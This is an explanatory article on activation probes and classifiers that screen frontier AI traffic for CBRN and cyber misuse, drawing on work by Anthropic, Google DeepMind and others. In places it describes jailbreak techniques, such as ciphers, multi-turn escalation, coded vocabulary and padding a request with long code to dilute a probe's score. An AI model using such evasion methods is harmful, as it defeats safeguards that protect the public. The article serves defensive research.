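# Activation probes as misuse safeguards in deployed frontier AI models

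## Why developers screen traffic, and what a probe is

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores text using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing that text. Some companies that run frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, use probes to guard against misuse, particularly requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The probe runs on every conversation. When its score is high, the system passes the conversation to a larger classifier that needs more computation. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, published detailed papers on such systems in January 2026.

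### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers' first defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it usually refuses plainly worded ones, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. But attackers can use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. Kumari, in the newspaper guide *Explained*, writes that jailbreaks exploit a gap between two aims of training, following instructions and refusing harmful ones. Some attackers disguise the request with role-play or a cipher, while others start with innocent questions and work towards the harmful request over several turns. Odd capitalisation has also worked.

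*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much refusal training adds when people try hard to get round it. The researchers took a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise, in which invited outsiders attack a system, and ran them against several versions of Claude. About 16% of the prompts extracted harmful detail from a version with no safety training, and about 14% did so from a version with refusal training. Adding a separate classifier on the inputs cut the rate to 2%, and adding another on the outputs cut it to 0.5%. The absolute rates mean little, because many attackers had softened their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave little away. The attackers had also written these prompts against a model that already had refusal training, so the comparison probably understates what such training does against less determined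 users. Refusal training stops those users most easily, but they are not the ones developers worry about most.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also write, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, that current methods of training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough. They turn instead to monitoring, which uses additional systems to watch for harmful requests once a model is in use.

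### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works repeatedly is a bigger worry than one that extracts a single dangerous fact. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such a jailbreak in effect gives the attacker a model without safeguards.

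They concentrate on it because a novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so occasional successes are of limited use. Their illustrative model, which they do not offer as a precise estimate, gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten about 0.6% of the time. Real steps are not independent and real attackers can try again, but the model shows why a safeguard that sometimes fails may still be worth having.

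Other researchers define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer system, defines it as success on "a majority of target queries". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different teams are therefore hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a graded alternative for cyber misuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover.

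Jailbreaks were still a problem in July 2026, by FAR.AI's measure. Timm's team tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 each, respectively. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even after trying a further 500 combinations from an experienced attacker. The team did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, though these are often stronger. It tentatively credits the more resistant models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, but the test cannot separate the contribution of classifiers from that of the rest of the system.

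### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A classifier for misuse takes in the tokens of an exchange, or something computed from them, and produces a raw score, the logit. The logit $z$ can be any number, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88 and a logit of −2 to about 0.12. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it.

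Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each of eight exchanges is harmful. Five are harmless and score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, the last being a toxicology student's homework. Three are harmful and score 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all three harmful exchanges but also flags the student. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is one in five, and its false negative rate, the share of harmful exchanges it misses, is zero. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the student get an answer, but also the person behind the harmful exchange that scored 0.60. The false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to one in three. No threshold gets all eight right, because the homework scores higher than one of the harmful exchanges, so avoiding both errors would take a better classifier.

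Nearly all traffic on a real service is harmless, so even a small false positive rate affects many people. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false positives. Developers therefore tend to decide how many false positives they can tolerate and accept the resulting detection rate. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They set a looser limit of 5% for WildChat's single-turn queries and for OR-Bench, a test set with many harmless prompts that look harmful. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted mixture of false positives and false negatives, with the heaviest weight on false positives in benign traffic.

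### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published its first system of this type, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and restricted classes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

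The researchers used the rules to generate synthetic training data. A language model without refusal training wrote questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they prompted a model to invent new attacks. They also added benign queries from contractors to reduce false positives. They then fine-tuned two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier judged the user's prompt. At every token of the answer, the output classifier scored whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the score passed the threshold. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

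The published results come from two versions of the system. The red-teamers attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

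The low overhead figures come from a later version, which used classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues later cite 0.38% as the old system's refusal rate on production traffic, but in the original paper it is the increase over an unguarded model. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

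People competing for a prize test a system harder than synthetic prompts do. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past its classifiers in a demonstration on chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions, and estimated their effort at about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could have patched them.

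The classifiers worked well, though imperfectly, but they added nearly a quarter more compute to every conversation, which is a lot for catching a very rare kind of user. Cunningham and colleagues write that the overhead and the refusals together "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Meanwhile, attackers had found ways to disguise an answer so that it looked innocent when read without the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that judges the question and answer together, but it used about 50% more compute than the classifiers it replaced. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the newer work, says the work set out to reduce both the extra compute and the needless refusals. Probes were the main way of reducing the compute.

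### What a probe reads

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer takes the numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, often thousands long. These lists, called activations, encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, and the model uses them to generate the next token. Anthropic describes them as intermediate computations that are normally "used, then discarded".

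A probe makes use of them before they go. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, the calculation for the token at position $t$ is

$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

where $x_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ is an equally long list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The result is a logit, to which the developer applies a threshold as before. The weights come from training on exchanges that carry a label of harmful or harmless, and the model underneath stays as it was. The technique began as a diagnostic tool: Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to see what each layer made easy to classify, and compared them to thermometers that take a reading without affecting the thing they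 measure.

A probe adds much less computation than an external classifier, which is a separate language model that has to process the whole conversation again. The probe reuses activations that the guarded model already computes to produce its answer. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% overhead, while a probe adds virtually none.

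A second argument for probes is that they may be harder to evade. A request in cipher can look like noise to a text filter, but the model has to recover the meaning to help, and that meaning may then show up in its activations. Anthropic likens the probe's signal to the model's "gut intuitions" and argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than final output. Timm and colleagues recommend activation monitors for similar reasons. The argument is plausible, but the early Anthropic study did not test it, because none of the attackers whose prompts it used were trying to evade a probe.

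Access to the model's original computations may also give a monitor only a small advantage. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained to detect whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in its data. Some monitors had access to the computations that produced the answer. Others had only the same model's computations from processing an altered copy of the transcript, with different wording, formatting or system instructions. The monitors with original access did better in every setting, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. All of these monitors used the model's internal computations, so the result does not show that plain text would have worked as well. The experiment also did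 not cover misuse or use linear probes. But misuse screening depends mostly on what a conversation contains, so access to the original run presumably matters even less there. A stronger argument for probes is that they need little extra computation.

Probes take little compute, which is also why they usually screen all traffic. Most exchanges score low and get no further screening. The system sends the rest to an external classifier, which is slower and takes more compute but is more accurate. In Anthropic's design, a high probe score never blocks an answer by itself. A false alarm at this stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low.

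## How a probe is trained to score a conversation as it unfolds

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scores an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. Users see the answer as the model generates it, so if the probe scored it only at the end, they would already have read any harmful part. But each training example has only one label, which covers the question and the complete answer. Much of the probe's design deals with how to learn to score partial answers from these labels.

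### One score per token

At each token, the researchers join the lists of activations from all the model's layers end to end:

$$\psi_t = [\phi_t^{(1)}; \phi_t^{(2)}; \dots; \phi_t^{(L)}]$$

Here $\phi_t^{(\ell)}$ is the list from layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The probe then computes the same kind of linear score as before, with a longer input:

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

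The probe has a separate weight in $W$ for every activation in every layer, but it is still tiny by the standards of language models. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues, including two of the original paper's lead authors, rebuilt this kind of probe on small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On Llama 3.1 8B, their own version of the probe has about 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning the model as a classifier adds about 90 million.

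The probe computes each score from the activations at a single token $t$, but the score can reflect everything up to that point. The model reads from left to right, so those activations depend on the user's question and the answer so far, but not on later tokens. This helps the probe detect disguised answers. For example, Anthropic describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looks innocent by itself, but the model needs the code from the question to write it, and the probe reads the model's activations as it writes.

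The training data are synthetic exchanges generated from written rules, as for the first Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each exchange with a probability of being harmful. Plain harmful-or-harmless labels from the data pipeline worked about as well. The researchers trained the probe on roughly a quarter of the available exchanges because more examples did not improve it.

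The researchers also found it far quicker to recompute the activations during training than to save them in advance, because saving them meant moving so much data in and out of storage. Since a probe is so small, they could also train several variants at once on the same activations.

### Why ordinary training goes wrong

The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier is binary cross-entropy. For a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and a predicted probability $p$, it is

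$$\ell(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is close to zero when the prediction is close to the label and grows without limit as the prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The obvious way to train the probe would be to give every token its exchange's label and average the losses.

Suppose that two training exchanges open with the same harmless discussion of how vaccines are made. In one, the user then gets advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. In the other, the user asks about storage temperatures. Every token in the first exchange has the label 1, including the tokens of the harmless opening, and every token in the second has the label 0. The activations during the shared opening are identical, so the probe has to give both the same probability. Its average loss there is

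$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% chance of harm for an ordinary conversation about vaccines.

The developer wants to know whether anything harmful has appeared yet, and during the opening nothing has. The 50% is correct only as a forecast of how these two exchanges end, and that forecast depends on the mix of training examples, which contains far more harmful exchanges than real traffic does. The problem can affect a lot of text, since the weapons-related exchanges used by He and colleagues average about 3,000 tokens.

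### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The researchers made two changes to ordinary training. One was to average the logits over a sliding window of the most recent $M$ tokens before computing the loss:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They used $M = 16$. The averaging reduces the effect of single tokens that happen to score high, such as the name of a toxin in a history essay. An example with a window of three tokens shows the difference between one such spike and a sustained run:

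| Logits for five tokens | Averages over three tokens | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 4, −3, −3 | −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | −0.67 |
| −3, 3, 3, 3, −3 | 1, 3, 1 | 3 |

After averaging, the first sequence's logit never rises above −0.67, a probability of about 0.34, while the second's reaches 3, or about 0.95. Ranking by the highest raw logit would instead make the first sequence look more harmful, because it peaks at 4 and the second at 3.

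A window of 16 tokens is much more resistant to spikes. If the other 15 tokens all score −3, a single token would need a logit above 45 to bring the average above zero. But the score also responds more slowly to real harm. Eight consecutive tokens at 3 bring the average only to zero if the other eight score −3, so a very short harmful passage could go unnoticed.

The researchers tried windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The probe did best at around 16 and worse at both extremes. During training, they left the first 15 positions out of the loss because those positions lack a full window. If an exchange was shorter than 16 tokens, they averaged over the available tokens and made one prediction.

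### Weighting the loss towards the highest scores

Averaging does not solve the problem of the harmless opening, which can last for hundreds of tokens. For that, the researchers changed how much each position counts towards the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the exchange and $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability. The weights $w_t$ come from a softmax, which turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one, with larger shares for higher logits. Raising the temperature $\tau$ evens out the shares, from almost all the weight on the highest logit when $\tau$ is near zero to nearly equal weights when $\tau$ is very large. The researchers used $\tau = 1$.

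Take an exchange with just two positions, whose smoothed logits are −3 and 3. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05 and $e^{3}$ about 20.1, the first position gets 0.25% of the weight and the second gets 99.75%. The effect on the loss depends on the label:

| Label of the exchange | Loss at −3 | Loss at 3 | Plain average | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.06 |
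| Harmless | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 | 3.04 |

A plain average penalizes the two cases equally. In the harmful exchange, however, the probe gives the opening a low score and the later harm a high one, as the developer wants, so the weighted loss is close to zero. In the harmless exchange, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss counts it almost in full. This weighting suits a system that scores answers continuously, because one high score is enough to flag the exchange, whatever the scores at other positions.

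A probe cannot keep its loss low by scoring everything as harmless, because the weights are relative. If every position in a harmful exchange has a logit of −3, all positions get equal weight and the loss is 3.05. The probe can reduce that loss only by raising its score somewhere in the exchange, and doing so increases the loss on harmless exchanges least at positions where the two kinds of exchange differ.

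In longer exchanges, a single high score gets a smaller share of the weight. One position scoring 3 gets about 80% of the weight when 99 others score −3, but only about 12% when 2,999 others do. After smoothing, though, high scores rarely occur alone. In an exchange of 3,000 positions, 50 scoring 3 would together get about 87% of the weight if the rest scored −3.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say they did not weight positions by the logit's absolute value because a logit of −3 would then count as much as a logit of 3. The loss would again penalise the probe for confidently and correctly scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

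The method resembles the softmax probe that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, alongside other ways of combining token scores such as the mean, the maximum and the last token's score. Their softmax probe takes a weighted average of the tokens' logits and makes one prediction for the whole text. The Anthropic probe makes a prediction at every position, and the softmax weights apply to the losses instead of the logits. It therefore needs no softmax after training, when it scores answers that are still being generated.

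### The running average in use

When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average:

$$s_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\, s_{t-1}$$

The moving average combines the latest logit with the previous score, so the influence of older tokens shrinks with every step but never disappears completely. It replaces the sliding window for convenience, because it keeps only one number in memory for each conversation, while the window has to keep the last 16 logits.

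The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the score responds. He et al. use 0.1 and average logits already smoothed with the window. For example, if the average is applied to raw logits with $\gamma = 0.1$ and the score is −3, a single token at 4 raises it only to −2.3, while seven tokens in a row at 3 raise it just above zero. The 16-token window responds similarly. In the earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng et al. used 0.5 and averaged probabilities instead of logits. At that setting, a single high-scoring token can raise the score above 0.5.

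A probe for long texts should not average over all tokens, because a dangerous request may be a small fraction of the prompt. In that study, the mean-token probe, which averages this way, performed worse than even the smallest separate classifier in the comparison. The same training gave much better results when the final score was the highest value of a moving average.

The probe's scores are smoothed with a window during training and with a moving average in use. The researchers did not try the moving average in training because the window worked well and was easy to implement. Their test results already include any harm this switch does to performance.

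### Tests on 7,000 red-teaming exchanges

To measure how well a probe works by itself, the researchers trained one on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get harmful CBRN information. None of these red-teamers' work had been used to train classifiers, so earlier training on a particular attacker's style could not improve the probe's results. A language model graded the answers against a list of the information a harmful answer would contain, and further filters removed refusals.

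The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers that also judge question and answer together. The "small" one is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one comes from an internal model about a third the size. To make the comparison fair, they set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the harmless conversations in WildChat.

The probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one, even though it is only a weighted sum and the external classifiers are complete language models. With activations from all layers, its attack success rate was about 1.4%, or roughly 100 of 7,000 exchanges. This made it a candidate for the first stage of a cascade.

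The earlier Anthropic study found a wider gap. Its moving-average probe performed between two classifiers that would use about 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. The two studies used different models and attacks, and the earlier one screened only prompts, so the new loss may not be the only cause of the improvement.

The test probably makes the 1.4% look better than it should. The researchers count an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even if the user has already received something harmful, which they acknowledge may underestimate the attack success rate. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not cover very long conversations. They compared variants of the probe on this same collection, which gives the winning variant a slight advantage.

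The most important limitation is that the attacks are fixed, whereas a red-teamer facing the probe would see the refusal and try something else. According to the earlier study, this is a particular concern for probes, which may withstand direct attacks less well than a separate classifier because they are part of the model under attack. A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing designs, but it cannot show how well any of them would resist a determined attacker.

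### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers also trained probes with parts of the design removed. A probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one improved it, and using both worked best. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact figures in the text.

They also tried two losses that Sharma and colleagues had proposed for the first Constitutional Classifiers. One uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position:

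$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(\bar{z}_s)$$

Training on the maximum score matches how the system works in practice, since one high score is enough to stop an answer. However, each training step learns only from the highest-scoring position. If the probe's highest score early in training falls on an irrelevant phrase, the rest of the exchange does nothing to correct it. The other loss starts with ordinary predictions and gradually shifts to the maximum, which makes early training more stable. The smoothed softmax loss outperformed both. It also concentrates on the highest scores, but every position contributes something.

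The researchers compared probes that read every layer, every second layer and every fourth layer, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the probe read fewer layers. This is possibly because different layers encode different evidence of harm, though they did not test this. Reading every layer also means the developer does not have to guess which one is best.

Which numbers a probe takes from each layer may matter as much. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which most earlier probes read. He et al. compared all three sources and found that probes did better on attention or MLP output than on the residual stream. For chemical weapons, probes on MLP output did better by between 6.6 and 12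 points, depending on the model.

These points are on the log-space AUROC scale, which is roughly the average share of harmful exchanges caught as the false positive rate varies from 0.1% to 10%, weighted toward the lower rates. Perfect detection scores 100% and guessing scores about 2%. The measure suits misuse screening because a classifier that catches harmful exchanges only at a high false positive rate is of little use.

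### False alarms on ordinary science

The probe's one clear disadvantage in Anthropic's tests was that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. All three refused the same share of WildChat, but that dataset is mostly everyday conversation, so a classifier can do well on it and still flag too many questions from biologists and chemists. The second check in the deployed system makes these errors less serious.

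He and colleagues attribute such false alarms partly to the training loss. Its softmax weighting concentrates on the highest-scoring part of an exchange, so the probe can get a low loss on a harmful exchange by giving a high score to one short stretch. The names of pathogens and toxins make such a stretch easy to find, but they also occur in legitimate research. They note that the false alarms persisted even though the original training data contained many benign scientific examples, so adding more may not be enough.

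Their tests suggest that the choice of harmless examples greatly affects a probe's score. When they mixed the 7,000 red-teaming exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations, the Constitutional Classifiers++ design scored 86.66% on the log-space scale on the model Qwen3 8B. When they used only biology conversations, both policy-violating and harmless, none of the existing designs scored above about 53% on the same model. The specialist vocabulary of the biology conversations probably explains a large part of the drop, but not all of it, because the harmful examples also differ between the two tests.

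As a remedy, they replace the softmax with an average over the $K$ highest smoothed logits in the exchange:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{z}_t$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring positions, with $K = 8$. Training applies one cross-entropy loss to this average. The loss is low for a harmful exchange only if several windows score high, and for a harmless exchange only if its eight highest-scoring windows score low on average. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight windows and meet the requirement for a harmful exchange.

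The training loss also penalizes large variation in the logits within a harmless exchange, with more weight on higher-scoring positions, to discourage isolated peaks. Harmful exchanges are exempt because real evidence of harm can occur in separate places, such as a request near the start and further details much later. Applying the penalty to all exchanges usually reduced performance.

On chemical weapons, the combined method improved the score of the Constitutional Classifiers++ design by about two to three points:

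| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed softmax loss, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 78.93% | 73.45% | 76.41% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 80.96% | 75.52% | 77.60% |
| The same, with the variation penalty | 81.68% | 76.22% | 78.14% |

Most of the gain comes from averaging the highest windows. On Llama, the gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the evidence there is weaker than for the other two models. The gains on the biology conversations were larger but varied more between models. The new method scored 68.29% on Llama, compared with 53.53% for the best existing design, but led by less than a percentage point on Gemma.

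The paper's headline result is a 35.55% improvement in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate. This is a relative gain, so a probe that had caught 50% would now catch about 68%. All these results come from models far smaller than Claude, and the attacks were again fixed. He and colleagues report that even the new method performs worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, especially those with many turns. A run of high scores there may just mean that two people are discussing microbiology in detail, and using a longer window or a stricter average would not distinguish that from a plan to cause harm.

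## Keeping probes accurate on long and unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often miss cyberattack requests in long ones, such as a one-line request for help breaking into a server added to an entire codebase. They were building probes to catch such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens at once, but the attack prompts in the training data were all shorter than 10,000 tokens.

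A change in input length is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. The researchers also tested their probes on multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and traffic from a different Google product. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and network defenders make much the same requests, and both sound a lot like ordinary programmers.

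Unlike Anthropic's probe, the one from Kramár's team read only the user's input, and used activations from only one layer, halfway through the model. The team did not compare the two approaches.

### Dilution and false alarms

Each prompt gets a single score, so the probe has to combine the scores of up to a million tokens. The simplest way is mean pooling, which averages them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

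Here $w \cdot x_j$ is a linear probe's score for token $j$, leaving out the constant, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, which score 5 each, and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 2, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{100 \times 5 + 99{,}900 \times (-1)}{100{,}000} = -0.994$$

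which is almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with nothing harmful in it. The harmful passage would have to fill a sixth of the prompt to bring the mean up to zero, so an attacker could hide a request from this probe just by adding harmless code.

Using the highest token score instead of the mean solves that problem but causes false alarms. Suppose that one ordinary token in a million happens to score above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of setting off the probe. For a harmless prompt of a million tokens, the chance is

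$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

This calculation treats the tokens as independent. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a threshold that works well on short prompts would still produce far more false alarms on long ones.

### Designs between the mean and the maximum

The researchers' more elaborate probes pass each token's activations through an MLP with two layers of 100 units, which outputs $y_j$ for token $j$. Several "heads" then score this output. Head $h$ computes a score $s_{h,j} = v_h \cdot y_j$ and, in some designs, an attention weight $a_{h,j} = e^{q_h \cdot y_j}$, where $v_h$ and $q_h$ are the head's own learned weight vectors.

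An attention probe takes a weighted average for each head and adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j}\, s_{h,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j}}$$

Tokens with a high attention weight count for more, so the probe can learn to discount irrelevant text. But every token has some weight, and in a very long prompt the small weights add up. If each harmful token in the example above gets about 148 ($e^5$) times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage has 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but only 13% in the 100,000-token prompt.

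The probe can compute this average as it reads, without going back over earlier tokens. For a single head, the update is

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(s_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{a_{n+1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} a_j}$$

This resembles the moving average in Anthropic's probe, except that $\beta$ tends to shrink as the prompt gets longer. A harmful request therefore moves the score less when it comes after a million tokens of code.

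The MultiMax design avoids dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\, s_{h,j}$$

The researchers eventually selected a compromise, the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means. It takes an attention-weighted average over every window of $w$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For a single head,

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}$$

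They used windows of 10 tokens and 10 heads. McKenzie and colleagues had already tried the highest rolling mean without the attention weights. The table compares the designs, with one head each, on the prompts from the example and on a harmless prompt with one stray token that scores 5:

| Design | Harmful passage in 200 tokens | Same passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless 100,000 tokens with one stray |
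|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.96 | −0.22 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling attention | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Only rolling attention gets all three right, but this depends on the stray token having an ordinary attention weight. If the token had the same weight as a harmful token, its window would score 4.66 and the probe would flag the prompt.

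### Nine test sets and one weighted error

The training data contained 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers left out long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive when they tried them. They then tested the probes on nine datasets.

Four of these datasets are harmless. One has about 33,000 short coding prompts from ordinary traffic. Another has 812 coding prompts that the researchers padded with GitHub repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other two contain "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. One has single questions and the other has whole conversations.

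The other five contain attacks: short requests, long prompts, conversations that start innocently and escalate, short requests altered with published jailbreak techniques, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. In the long prompts, the harmful request appears at the start of a large body of code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

They combined the nine error rates $e_i$ into a weighted average:

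$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted error gives false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false positives on hard negatives a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on an ordinary dataset therefore counts as much as missing another 10% of the attacks in one attack dataset. The low weight on hard negatives reflects the view that wrongly flagging a security question matters less than wrongly flagging an unrelated one. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on a separate set of short prompts.

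### Results on long prompts

The results include three Gemini models that the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.55 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 8.63 |
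| Attention | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.17 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.76 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 38.14 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.85 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.72 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 3.71 |
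| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |

The mean linear probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks but only about 10% of the short ones. It also flagged none of the long ordinary prompts, so Kramár and colleagues' results contradict their remark that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs.

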